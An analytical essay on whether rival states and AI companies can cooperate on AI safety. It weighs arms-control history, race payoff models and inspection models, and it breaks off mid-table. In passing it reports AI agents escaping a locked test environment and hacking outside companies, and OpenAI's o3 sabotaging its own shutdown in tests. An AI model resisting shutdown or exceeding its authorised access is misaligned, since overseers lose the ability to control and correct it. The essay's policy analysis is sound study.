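# Can rivals cooperate on AI safety? The case against, and the record of nuclear, aviation and biological safety regimes

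## The claim that cooperation cannot work, and the kinds of cooperation it covers

Cooperation on AI safety means any arrangement through which states or companies that compete in artificial intelligence (AI) act together to reduce its dangers. Those dangers include AI-assisted cyberattacks, new biological weapons, and AI systems that escape their operators' control. Governments and companies have tried some of these arrangements, and researchers have proposed many more. Many strategists think the ambitious ones are hopeless between rivals. They argue that each side gains too much by pushing ahead, and that neither could tell whether the other was keeping its word.

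*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) is one of the plainest statements of the view that cooperation cannot work. Michaela Dodge works at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think-tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They expect China to sign an AI agreement in order to cheat on it, while American law would hold American firms to its terms. They see an "essentially zero" likelihood that any treaty will limit advanced work in autocracies, and they want the United States to deny China chips and know-how and to develop AI as fast as it can.

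Others reach the same conclusion from quite different premises. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, carries extreme risks. But in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he calls a safety treaty "fanciful", because governments that understand the danger will also understand how much they could gain by winning. *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026), published by the Internet Governance Project, responds to the AI company Anthropic, which asked in June 2026 for the option of a coordinated pause. The paper expresses doubt that AI will escape control at all. It also argues that governments would not trust each other, would not open their software and hardware to foreign inspectors, and could not punish a large state that broke the deal.

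Companies face a version of the same problem. The title of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) refers to a situation in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither did. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, in which they acknowledged that no company could risk slowing down alone. They asked Washington to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for setting the pace of development (Fortune, 2026). According to the Center for American Progress, an American think-tank, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused training after their models hacked into other organisations' sites, then largely restarted once they had strengthened their safeguards. A company can therefore stop by itself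 for a while, but it cannot make its competitors wait. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic's conditions for a credible slowdown include the participation of several leading companies in several countries, each able to check on the others.

The claim's critics are also a mixed group. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) argues that human inspectors inside AI companies could police a slowdown without new technology. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) makes the more modest argument that the risk of working with a rival depends on what the two work on.

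Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In late 2026 the United States and China lead the field. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, calling them "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers". A few American companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the strongest models. Chinese models trail by some months, and Axios reports that those with open weights, which anyone can download and run, are closing the gap. The American lead is largely due to compute, the processing power needed to train and run AI models, which comes mainly from specialised chips in data centres. The leading companies do not fully control their systems. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies.

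### Five kinds of cooperation

Bucknall and colleagues use "cooperation" to cover both coordination, in which parties pursue a common goal separately, and collaboration, in which they work jointly. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union coordinated when they signed a statement of shared aims in Seoul in 2024. The British and American AI safety institutes collaborated when they tested models together. But sorting arrangements by how much they require of the parties is more useful for judging whether rivals can cooperate. Most proposals fall into five categories: exchanging safety knowledge, notifying others of incidents, setting common standards, allowing outside inspection, and limiting development.

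Exchanging safety knowledge is the least demanding kind of cooperation. In the early 1960s, as Bucknall and colleagues recount, the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. The United States was safer if Soviet weapons could not go off by accident, whether or not Moscow offered anything in return. The prediction that a rival will cheat does not apply here, because the rival has promised nothing. But some safety techniques also make a model more useful, so the side that is ahead in AI may hesitate to share them. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers.

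In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Lonergan classes it as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step, such as a hotline or a notification, that reduces misunderstanding without limiting capability. Critics of a treaty point out that a state could hide a forbidden training run. A hotline doesn't have this problem because it forbids no runs. Notifying others of an incident does require a government to admit that something has gone wrong, and it can keep quiet about an embarrassing accident. The other side is then roughly where it would have been without a hotline.

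Under common standards, developers test or build their systems in an agreed way. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) proposes that the two governments start with how to test models for extreme risks, and compares such tests to crash tests for cars before sale. A company that runs an agreed test can still build a stronger model next month, so the argument that nobody will give up the race is much weaker here. Bucknall and colleagues add that standards mostly consist of what all parties already know, so sharing them reveals little sensitive information. They also warn that states and firms bend standards to favour their own industries.

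The objections begin to have force when cooperation includes outside inspection. Choussat and Khoja propose giving American and Chinese inspectors access to each other's leading AI companies, including read-only access to messages, code and records of computing use, which would expose a great deal. But some objections to a pause do not apply to inspection itself. Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy whose questions appear in Marginal Revolution's *A bilateral AI pause?* (2026), asks who would decide that a pause had achieved its aim, and whether the US government would have to stop investors from funding laboratories in third countries. Neither question arises if inspectors only confirm that a company ran the safety tests it reported.

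Limits on development are the most demanding kind of cooperation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a group of states that would cap the size of training runs and restrict dangerous research, while keeping current applications available. Every objection so far applies fully to this proposal. It also depends on most of the other kinds of cooperation, since nobody can enforce a cap without agreed measurements and some way to check compliance.

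The milder kinds of cooperation are also open to criticism. Dodge and Hochberg point to Atoms for Peace, the programme that President Eisenhower proposed in 1953 to share civilian nuclear technology under international supervision. Some of the technology and trained staff ended up in weapons programmes. Even the least demanding cooperation can backfire if it spreads the capability it was meant to control. However, this argument concerns what each side hands over, which the parties can choose item by item. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, for example, favour a modest exchange of technical practices and would keep export controls and access to American models out of the talks.

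### The vocabulary of the dispute

Positive-sum cooperation leaves every party better off than it would be without cooperating. This may not be enough to make rivals cooperate, because they also care about relative gains, meaning how much each gains compared with the other. The leader can see a safety method that helps both sides as a loss if it helps the laggard more. Relative gains matter most where one side fears breakout, which means leaving or cheating on an agreement fast enough to win a decisive lead before others can respond.

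Verification means collecting and judging evidence on whether parties are keeping an agreement. A state can do part of this from a distance with its national technical means, which are monitoring tools, such as satellites, that it can use without the other side's help. Other evidence requires access. The standard example is the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which uses accounting, seals, cameras and inspections to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

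The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why access should be harder to grant for AI in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). Governments have managed to regulate nuclear physics and chemistry, which, like AI, are dual use, meaning that they have both civilian and military applications. Vaynman and Volpe therefore look at two further properties. Distinguishability is how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. Integration is how widely a technology is used across the armed forces and the economy, and so how much an inspection of it may reveal. When distinguishability is low and integration is high, the parties face a transparency–security trade-off, in which the access that proves compliance may also expose secrets that a rival can exploit. Vaynman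 and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone" of arms control and place AI in it. An IAEA inspector who visits a power reactor learns little about the host's conventional forces, but an inspector with access to a country's leading AI models might learn a lot.

Neither property is wholly fixed. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they had put the missiles in hardened underground silos to protect them from attack and left the space rockets above ground, so outsiders could easily tell them apart. Vaynman and Volpe hope for something similar with AI, and suggest that a "cartel" of leading states and companies could require military systems to carry distinctive markers or run on separate hardware.

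### Three meanings of "infeasible"

Someone who calls cooperation on AI infeasible may mean that it is impossible in principle, impossible under present politics, or possible but too weak to matter. Writers shift between these meanings, and Dodge and Hochberg use at least two of them when they argue that inspectors could never see what matters in AI and that Beijing does not want to comply.

Vaynman and Volpe come closest to claiming that cooperation is impossible in principle. They write that AI's spread through the economy and the armed forces creates barriers to cooperation "regardless of political conditions". But the barrier they describe is the exposure of secrets, which rules out cooperation only if states will always consider it too harmful to accept. Choussat and Khoja think the exposure would do less harm than it seems, since employees change jobs, companies publish research and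 spies steal much of the rest. So the disagreement is about how much a rival would learn from inspectors that it does not already learn, and how frightened governments would have to be to accept that exposure, both of which can change over time.

The Internet Governance Project argues that cooperation is impossible under present politics. Its members once tried to set up a neutral international body to identify the perpetrators of cyberattacks, and concluded that the hard part was getting rival states to commit to it, not knowing what to build. Choussat and Khoja accept much of this, and say so in their title, but they reply that political will can appear quickly after a shock. Trust may also matter less than sceptics suppose. According to Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), an unofficial American and Chinese dialogue on AI and national security has lasted through periods of high tension because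 of mutual interest, not mutual trust. But talking requires little of either side, so the dialogue's survival is weak evidence that an inspection regime would last.

Aschenbrenner objects that any agreement would be too weak. He thinks breakout would be too tempting for one to hold near the arrival of superintelligence, and that the odds of something "good-enough" are slim. He compares the prospect with climate treaties, which he regards as a much easier problem. This objection applies most strongly to the least demanding forms of cooperation. Nobody seriously doubts that two governments can open a hotline, but a sceptic can ask what difference it makes. Defenders of cooperation who retreat from treaties to hotlines are therefore defending something achievable, but they still have to show that it would matter.

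Each claim requires different evidence. One arrangement that worked between bitter rivals, over a technology with the same awkward properties, would refute the claim that cooperation is impossible in principle. The useful evidence against a claim about present politics is how earlier hostile governments came to agree, and how long it took them. Showing that an agreement mattered requires finding something a party did, or refrained from doing, because of it.

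### Why these cases, and the limits of analogy

Both camps already argue from overlapping parts of history. Dodge and Hochberg cite Germany's breaches of the Treaty of Versailles, which the other powers knew about and failed to punish, and what they regard as a very poor Soviet record of compliance. Choussat and Khoja cite the American and Russian inspectors who visited each other's bases and counted warheads for more than two decades. Selective examples cannot settle much, so the failures and successes are worth examining together and in more detail.

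Eight cases do this across all five kinds of cooperation. Four concern weapons: the failed 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy, the nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow, the Non-Proliferation Treaty with its inspectors, and the bans on biological and chemical weapons. Weapons alone would be a poor sample because private industry has a much stronger role in AI safety than it ever had in arms control, as McNamara (2024) observes in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*. Three more cases therefore cover civil aviation, the safety rules for dangerous biological research, and safety cooperation between competing companies. The eighth, the American and Chinese talks on AI since 2023, is the only case that doesn't rely on analogy.

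The analogies have often been criticised. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. Those works report large differences between the two technologies. Nuclear material is physical, while AI is mostly software. Governments controlled nuclear technology from the start, while private companies lead in AI, and AI develops faster. No event has produced the kind of agreement about AI's dangers that followed the bombing of Hiroshima. Hatz still defends the comparison, arguing that much of its value does not depend on close similarity. Nuclear history provides concepts such as deterrence, shows which approaches failed, and makes it easier to discuss radical proposals. These uses are real, but they don't help estimate how likely an AI agreement is to hold.

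Hatz notes that the nuclear age happened only once, that nobody can rerun the Cold War without its treaties to see what they changed, and that the historical record may be biased. The record probably over-represents successes, because signed treaties leave archives while talks that never began leave almost nothing, and cheating that no inspector caught is recorded as compliance. It can also under-represent successes, because an accident or a war that an agreement prevented leaves no trace.

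Eight cases cannot yield a success rate, and a case is informative about an argument only where it shares with AI the feature that the argument depends on. Civil aviation, for example, is good evidence about common standards between competitors but poor evidence about breakout, because no state could have gained a decisive lead by skipping maintenance checks.

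## The argument that rivals gain too much from racing

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that no treaty will be stable while the race is close. He gives three reasons: superintelligence will give whoever gets it first a decisive and lasting lead, governments that see the danger will also see what they could gain, and a secret crash programme could succeed before the side keeping the treaty found out.

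Dodge and Hochberg worry more about China than about superintelligence. They predict that Beijing would cheat and go unpunished, and they argue that a pause would help whichever side was behind. These claims would matter even if AI progressed slowly, so they need separate answers.

### A decisive and lasting lead

Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show how decisive a technological lead can be. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition was no larger, but it had guided weapons, early stealth aircraft and much better sensors. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people, and Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000. He attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years. Superintelligent AI might do decades of weapons research in a few years, so he thinks a lead of one to three years, or possibly a few months, could be just as decisive.

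Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner expects that, against a rival that has them, better sensors would find the submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones would sabotage the missiles, and improved defences would intercept the rest. The political scientist James Fearon disputes this in a chapter of Kreps and colleagues' collection. He argues that an attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at nearly the same moment, through thousands of steps that nobody can rehearse. He doubts that any AI could reliably estimate such a plan's chance of success. Defenders also have many countermeasures, including decoys, command systems cut off from outside networks, and bombs hidden in the attacker's country in advance. Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which nobody can safely invade even though its economy is tiny compared with America's.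 If he is right, even an enormous AI-driven boom would not let the United States conquer China, or China conquer the United States.

AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* takes the opposite view. Mobile launchers are easy to destroy once an attacker knows exactly where they are, and submarines are vulnerable once detected, so much of the attacker's problem is finding them, which AI might do well. A newsletter essay by pimpale, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, adds that the side with better AI could defeat new countermeasures faster than the other side could adapt. It estimates that breakout would take two to five years once one side had a sufficient lead in AI.

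Fearon's argument about confidence is the stronger one, since an attacker who misses one submarine may lose several cities. But he accepts that AI could somewhat improve a first strike's odds of success. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, whether or not they are right. A government that wrongly thinks its rival is about to neutralise its missiles may still race or attack.

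A lead might not last. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, reports Anthropic's estimate that others would match Mythos, its model for finding software vulnerabilities at scale, within six to 18 months. He thinks OpenAI may have done so by June 2026. Aschenbrenner himself warned in 2024 that poor security at American companies would let China steal the key methods or the finished models. He answers that past leads are a poor guide, because AI that automates AI research could turn a lead of months into a much larger one. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, agree that the lead is decisive only if capability jumps very fast. If it improves gradually, rivals can keep up. The first premise therefore depends on a speed of improvement that is plausible but not yet demonstrated.

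### Seeing both the danger and the prize

Some evidence suggests that officials think winning the AI race would bring large gains. Ferguson quotes the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, saying that it will be "game over" if America does not win in AI. But Bessent went on to describe the "ultimate threat" as somebody using biological data to produce something ten times worse than Covid, which would be a disaster for China too.

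Governments have also been slower to pursue a decisive lead in AI than Aschenbrenner expected. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach checked the 2024 forecasts and found them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. Commercial deals and looser export controls did not fit the security response Aschenbrenner had predicted. A government that believed a few months' lead would permanently settle the balance of power would have been unlikely to loosen its controls.

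Both governments may come to share Aschenbrenner's view, but a state that recognizes both the danger and the potential gain would still have to judge which is larger.

### How quick is breakout?

Aschenbrenner uses nuclear arms control to judge whether an AI treaty would be stable. The agreements of the 1980s left Washington and Moscow with thousands of weapons each, so neither could have gained much from a secret programme to build more. In a world with no nuclear weapons, the first state to build some would threaten everyone else. He thinks an AI treaty would be more like total nuclear disarmament, because a few months of secret work could bring an overwhelming advantage.

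A treaty that stopped both sides one step short of superintelligence would be as fragile as he fears. But his own comparison suggests a remedy: set the limit far enough back that a cheater would have a long way to go. Katzke and Futerman add that a superintelligence project would need huge data centres, which would be easy to spot by satellite. They concede that this could change if developers learn to spread training over many sites or to train with much less computing power. The margin also shrinks as AI speeds up research, so a limit that looks safe at first may not stay safe.

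Aschenbrenner would still offer China a deal once it was clear that the United States would win. China would get non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits, in return for safety rules and limits on who else could build superintelligence. But China would then have to trust the promises of a country that could overwhelm it. He also expects states to be strongly tempted to attack each other's computing clusters before anyone gets that far ahead.

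### A two-player example

Suppose two states each choose whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each scores 3. If only one races, it scores 4 and its rival scores 0. If both race, each scores 1. Each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, since 4 beats 3 and 1 beats 0. So both race and score 1, when they could have scored 3. *Who's Driving?* (2025) warns that the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental work, may become a game of this kind, known as a prisoner's dilemma, in which reckless acceleration is the winning choice.

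Now suppose that a race, whether one state runs it or both do, ends with probability *p* in a disaster worth −10 to each. A state that races alone gets 4 if all goes well and −10 if it does not:

4(1 − *p*) − 10*p* = 4 − 14*p*

This is more than the 3 from mutual restraint only if *p* is below 1/14, or about 7%.

| What the states do | Payoff with no risk | Payoff with risk *p* | Payoff at *p* = 10% |
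|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| This state races alone | 4 | 4 − 14*p* | 2.6 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 − 11*p* | −0.1 |
| This state holds back alone | 0 | −10*p* | −1 |

Above 7% the game becomes a stag hunt, named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, though any of them could leave to catch a hare alone. Each state does best by holding back if the other does too. But if the other races, racing is the better reply, because holding back alone would not prevent the disaster. Both states holding back and both racing are therefore stable outcomes, and which one they reach depends on whether they trust each other.

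The example also shows that rivals need less trust in each other to cooperate when the race is more dangerous. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *t*, it should hold back too when *t* is greater than (1 − *p*)/(13*p*), where *p* is the risk of disaster. It must be at least 69% sure of its rival when that risk is 10%, but only 31% sure when it is 20%.

I chose these payoffs only to illustrate the structure, and the threshold moves a great deal when they change.

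If the disaster is worth −100, the threshold falls to about 1%. If winning the race is worth 10 instead of 4, it rises to 35%. The example also treats each state as a single person with one set of interests. A 2023 essay in TIME argued that researchers and investors chasing fame and fortune may care about winning far more than their societies have reason to.

Leaders cannot observe the true risk, so they act on their own estimate of it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models the same choice, uses a figure of 15% from surveys of experts and describes it as very uncertain. At 15%, the states in the example are in a stag hunt. But leaders who put the risk at 5% will race whatever the experts think. One government's low estimate is enough to start a race. If one government puts the risk at 5% and the other at 20%, the first will race whatever the other does, and the second, expecting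 this, will race too. Shared evidence about the danger could therefore help a treaty more than it seems to, since it can change which game the two sides think they are playing.

### Reasons to think that the race is a stag hunt

Katzke and Futerman accept the premises of the case for racing but argue that they count against it. An AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also threaten the state that built it, if that state lost control of it. The sudden jump in capability that makes a lead decisive also leaves less time to work out how to control the system. Rivals would see the project as a threat to their survival and might attack it before it was finished. Even if the project succeeded, a handful of people would hold enough power to end the American democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

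They call the resulting game a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11% chance that its rival will too, so they think that far from perfect checks on an agreement could be enough.

Another example from the paper is less encouraging. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If it considers Chinese dominance at least as bad as losing control, it will build. It would hold back only if something brought the chance of a Chinese project below 10%. An agreement is possible in a stag hunt, but a state still needs good grounds to trust its rival.

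Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in Kreps and colleagues' collection that racing itself raises the risk. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies that let them relax safeguards if competitors did. Companies that had once held models back for many months were giving outside testers days or weeks. Brundage accepts that some of the speed came from better testing procedures, but he would then expect fewer known faults to have reached the public, and he does not think that happened.

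The example changes again if a second racer makes disaster more likely. If one state racing alone runs a 10% risk, and a second racer pushes that above about 18%, holding back becomes the better choice even against a rival that is racing. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* identifies the same possibility when the loser's AI can also cause a catastrophe, in which case mutual restraint can be the only stable outcome. The calculation shows that racing is not always the safe response to a rival that races, though it is hard to picture a government holding back because of it while its rival pulls ahead.

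Sarah Kreps, in the same collection as Brundage, thinks speed could help. She thinks the greatest danger is a long period when nobody knows how close anyone else is, so a fast, open race might be calmer than a slow, secret one. But her argument depends on openness as much as speed, and countries that fear losing have good reason to keep their progress secret.

### Why fear of disaster may not be enough

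*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) challenges the stag hunt most directly. It argues that if both sides suffer the catastrophe whatever either of them does, the same loss appears in every option and cancels out, so even a terrible disaster gives neither side a reason to wait. The worked example gives the same result when the rival is already racing. Both choices include a loss of 10*p*, so making the disaster worse doesn't change which choice is better. But the loss does not cancel when the rival is holding back, because then restraint prevents the disaster. The underlying disagreement between the two camps is about whether a state can still stop the race by staying out of it. A state is more likely to be able to do so early on, and when few countries are able to race.

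Relative gains are a more serious problem. Dodge and Hochberg expect states to undermine any rules that restrict their ability to improve their "relative standing". Suppose that each state in the example subtracts half of its rival's payoff from its own. Mutual restraint is then worth 1.5 and racing alone 4 − 9*p*, so the state races at any risk below about 28%, instead of 7%. A state that cared only about the gap would race at any risk below 100%, because a disaster that ruins both sides leaves the gap at zero. Few governments care only about the gap, since they also want to survive. But a moderate concern with relative position is enough to turn many stag hunts back into prisoner's dilemmas.

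In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was to fall behind a rival, and recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". They contrast this with the physicist Arthur Compton, who set the acceptable chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere at three in a million. The test went ahead because the scientists' calculations put the risk below that, so the case does not show whether they would have stopped at 10%.

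### Cheating, catching up and punishment

Dodge and Hochberg base their prediction of Chinese cheating largely on China's record in trade. They say China has taken the benefits of trade agreements while using state power to block enforcement. If it did the same with an AI treaty that American firms obeyed, the United States would be holding back alone, which is the worst outcome for it in the example if there is no risk of disaster.

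This is a better explanation of how China could cheat than of why it would want to. If Beijing thinks a race carries more than a 7% risk and trusts Washington to comply, it does better by complying than by cheating. Dodge and Hochberg do not consider whether Chinese leaders fear losing control of AI, though they give reasons to fear it. In a part of the article that they say Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote, they cite tests in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. Even when instructed to allow the shutdown, it resisted in seven. Dodge and Hochberg still recommend going as fast as possible.

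They have a stronger case when they say that a pause helps whoever is behind. If a treaty caps how capable models may be, the laggard can reach the cap and erase the leader's advantage. A treaty that slowed both sides equally would preserve more of the lead. The laggard also has a stronger reason to want an agreement, since it expects to lose the race, but it becomes more tempted to break the agreement as it catches up. The leader can sometimes slow down without any agreement. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to have a lead of about two years, partly so that it could use some of that time for safety, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* includes a case in which a frontrunner that fears catastrophe and expects to win chooses to pause.

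The Treaty of Versailles, Dodge and Hochberg's main example of unpunished cheating, is an imperfect guide to AI. Its limits applied mainly to a defeated Germany, and enforcing them meant confronting Germany. If one party to an AI agreement cheated, the other could respond more simply, by racing again. But Dodge and Hochberg note that the democracies failed to arm sufficiently even after Hitler had made his intentions plain. The threat to resume a race deters cheating only if the other side believes it and there is still time to catch up.

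### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues share much of this scepticism about treaties. They expect a voluntary moratorium to fail because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid, and because each side would suspect the other of secret work. But they also reject an American rush to build superintelligence, arguing that China would see the data centres from space and would not wait to learn whether America had won the race or lost control of the AI.

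Hendrycks and colleagues propose deterrence instead, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If a state bid for AI dominance, its rivals would disable the project, and because every state expects this, none would try. The rivals would start with spying and then move to covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail. If that failed, they could openly launch cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a state could protect its project by building underground, which would take three to five times as long and still leave the project open to hackers and disloyal staff.

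In terms of the example, sabotage lowers the reward for racing alone. Suppose there is no risk of disaster and a successful attack leaves the racer with 0. Racing alone then has a lower expected reward than mutual restraint once the chance of a successful attack exceeds 25%. Deterrence can therefore work on a government that does not believe AI is dangerous, which is its main advantage over an appeal to shared fear.

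Threatening to attack AI projects carries serious risks of its own. Katzke and Futerman list such attacks among the ways a race could lead to war between great powers. A strike that a state meant to keep limited might escalate. The threat also requires each side to recognise which projects are dangerous and to agree roughly on what would justify an attack. Otherwise a state might bomb a data centre that was only running a chatbot, or fail to notice a secret project until it was too late.

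Hendrycks and colleagues know this, and their remedies involve a good deal of cooperation. They want states to make clear which actions would provoke which responses, agree not to fortify their data centres, and accept inspections that separate threatening projects from ordinary services. They also suggest joint off-switches. In their view, the threat of sabotage gives a state leverage to demand inspections its rival would otherwise refuse. But leverage does not reveal hidden projects, and a state that cannot tell what its rival is training will struggle to enforce a treaty or to know when to carry out its threat.

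## The argument that an AI agreement could not be checked

If arms inspectors could go anywhere at any time, they would catch violations at once, and rivals would not need to trust each other. So fear of secret cheating cannot explain on its own why states so rarely agree to limit their weapons. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) attribute this to the transparency–security trade-off, in which access that is good enough to catch cheating may also show a rival how to win a war. Their mathematical model of this trade-off helps to show what a sceptic about AI agreements has to prove.

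### A deal without inspectors

In the model, one state, the builder, could develop a new weapon, and another, the monitor, wants to prevent it. In each period the monitor either offers to settle their disputes or takes a costly step, such as counter-arming or going to war. If the builder accepts, it then decides whether to work on the weapon in secret. Under an arms control deal, the builder does not arm and the monitor makes more generous offers in return. If the monitor catches the builder cheating, it stops making the generous offers, and both sides are back where they would have been without a deal.

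Without inspectors, the monitor has only its spies, intercepted messages and national technical means. Coe and Vaynman prove that a deal is then possible only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ −*k* + δλ[*W* − *V*]

The symbols mean the following:

- δ, which is below 1, is how much a state values the next period compared with this one.
- λ is the chance that one period of secret work produces the weapon.
- τ is the chance that the monitor detects a period of secret work that has not yet succeeded.
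- *S* is the surplus, or how much better off the two states are in total if they keep the deal than if it collapses.
- *k* is the cost of one period of secret work.
- *W* is how well the builder does once it has the weapon, and *V* is how well it does if the deal collapses first. *W* − *V* is therefore the prize for cheating successfully.

The right-hand side is the builder's temptation to cheat, and the left-hand side is the expected punishment, which is the loss of the surplus multiplied by the chance that the monitor finds out. In this model nobody can hide a finished weapon, so the monitor finds out if the work succeeds, and it may also detect work that has not succeeded yet.

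Suppose δ is 0.9, λ is 0.2, *k* is 0.1 and *S* is 1. If the prize is 3, the right-hand side is 0.44 and the left-hand side is 0.18 + 0.72τ, so the monitor needs at least a 36% chance of detecting the work. A prize of 5 raises that minimum to 86%. The table shows what happens when other assumptions change.

| Assumptions | Detection chance needed |
|---|---|
| Prize of 3 | 36% |
| Prize of 5 | 86% |
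| Prize of 3, but secret work succeeds 30% of the time instead of 20% | 70% |
| Prize of 3, but secret work earns 0.1 instead of costing 0.1 | 64% |
| The same, and the surplus falls from 1 to 0.8 | 86% |
| The same, but the surplus rises from 1 to 1.5 | 34% |

The last three rows show one way AI differs from most weapons. Coe and Vaynman treat arming as a pure cost, which is reasonable for a missile that sits in a silo. But a company that trains a stronger AI model can sell it. A secret model would be hard to sell openly, but its owner could still use it to write software or do research, so cheating might pay for itself. A deal would also save less money, because it would end the income from the work it stopped. But two governments that both fear an AI disaster would gain a great deal by avoiding one. That makes the surplus larger, so a shared fear of disaster can at least partly make up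 for weak monitoring.

The model favours arms control in one respect, because it assumes that the monitor's intelligence can miss cheating but never falsely indicates it. Anyone monitoring real data centres would have to deal with false alarms, and a deal that collapsed at each one would be worth less to both sides.

### The ceiling on openness

If its own intelligence is too weak, the monitor can ask the builder to admit inspectors, allow overflights or report on its activities. All of these raise τ. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspectors learn nothing except whether the builder is complying, some level of access will always make a deal possible, however large the prize. Under perfect monitoring, a builder that cheats does what it would have done with no deal, and the monitor sees this at once and responds as it would have done with no deal. The builder gains nothing that it could not have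 had anyway, and by keeping the deal both sides avoid the cost of an arms race. (In the table, a prize above about 5.6 would require a detection chance of more than 100%. This can't happen in the full model, where a larger prize also changes what each side gets without a deal.)

This is a problem for Aschenbrenner's argument that breakout would be too tempting for an AI treaty to hold. In the model, temptation makes closer monitoring necessary but never rules out a deal by itself. However, this result assumes that the monitor can respond as quickly under the deal as without it. A government that had closed its own AI laboratories might need months to reopen them, and a rival that had prepared in advance could use those months.

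The conclusion changes when inspectors learn other things too. Above some level of access, the monitor would know so much that it would do better to attack or out-arm the builder than to keep its promises. The builder foresees this and refuses. The monitor can exploit what it has learned, and the builder can shut the inspectors out and arm openly. If these two options are together worth more than everything there is to divide, no settlement can satisfy both sides. This creates the transparency–security trade-off, in which inspections must reveal enough to deter cheating but not so much that the monitor gains by breaking its promises. Suppose only an 86% chance of detection would deter cheating, but inspections that gave more than 60% would make an attack attractive. There is then no deal, even though both sides would like one.

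Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in several arms races that together account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses. The most successful limits of that period applied to large warships, which spies could watch being built. These cases show that leaders worried about what inspectors would learn, but it is harder to show that the worry decided the outcome, particularly in the Iraqi case, because Iraq and the United States had plenty of other reasons for hostility.

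The ceiling also depends on who is being inspected. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to harm a country's security less if its press is free and the sites belong to civilian companies, because outsiders already know a lot and few military secrets are nearby. American AI laboratories partly fit that description, though some also work for the armed forces and intelligence agencies. China is more closed, so the same inspection would probably harm its security more.

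### The "dead zone"

Some technologies both increase the inspection needed to detect cheating and reduce the inspection states will accept. To identify them, *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) rates 24 technologies with which modern states have armed themselves, from firearms and railcars to drones and cyber weapons. It rates each on how easily military uses can be told apart from civilian ones (distinguishability) and how widely the technology is used across the military and the civilian economy (integration). Several technologies changed over time, so there are 29 cases.

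| | Military use easy to tell from civilian | Military use hard to tell from civilian |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow use** | 2 cases, including long-range missiles since 1970. States reached agreements in both. | 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology. States reached agreements in three, some with intrusive inspections. |
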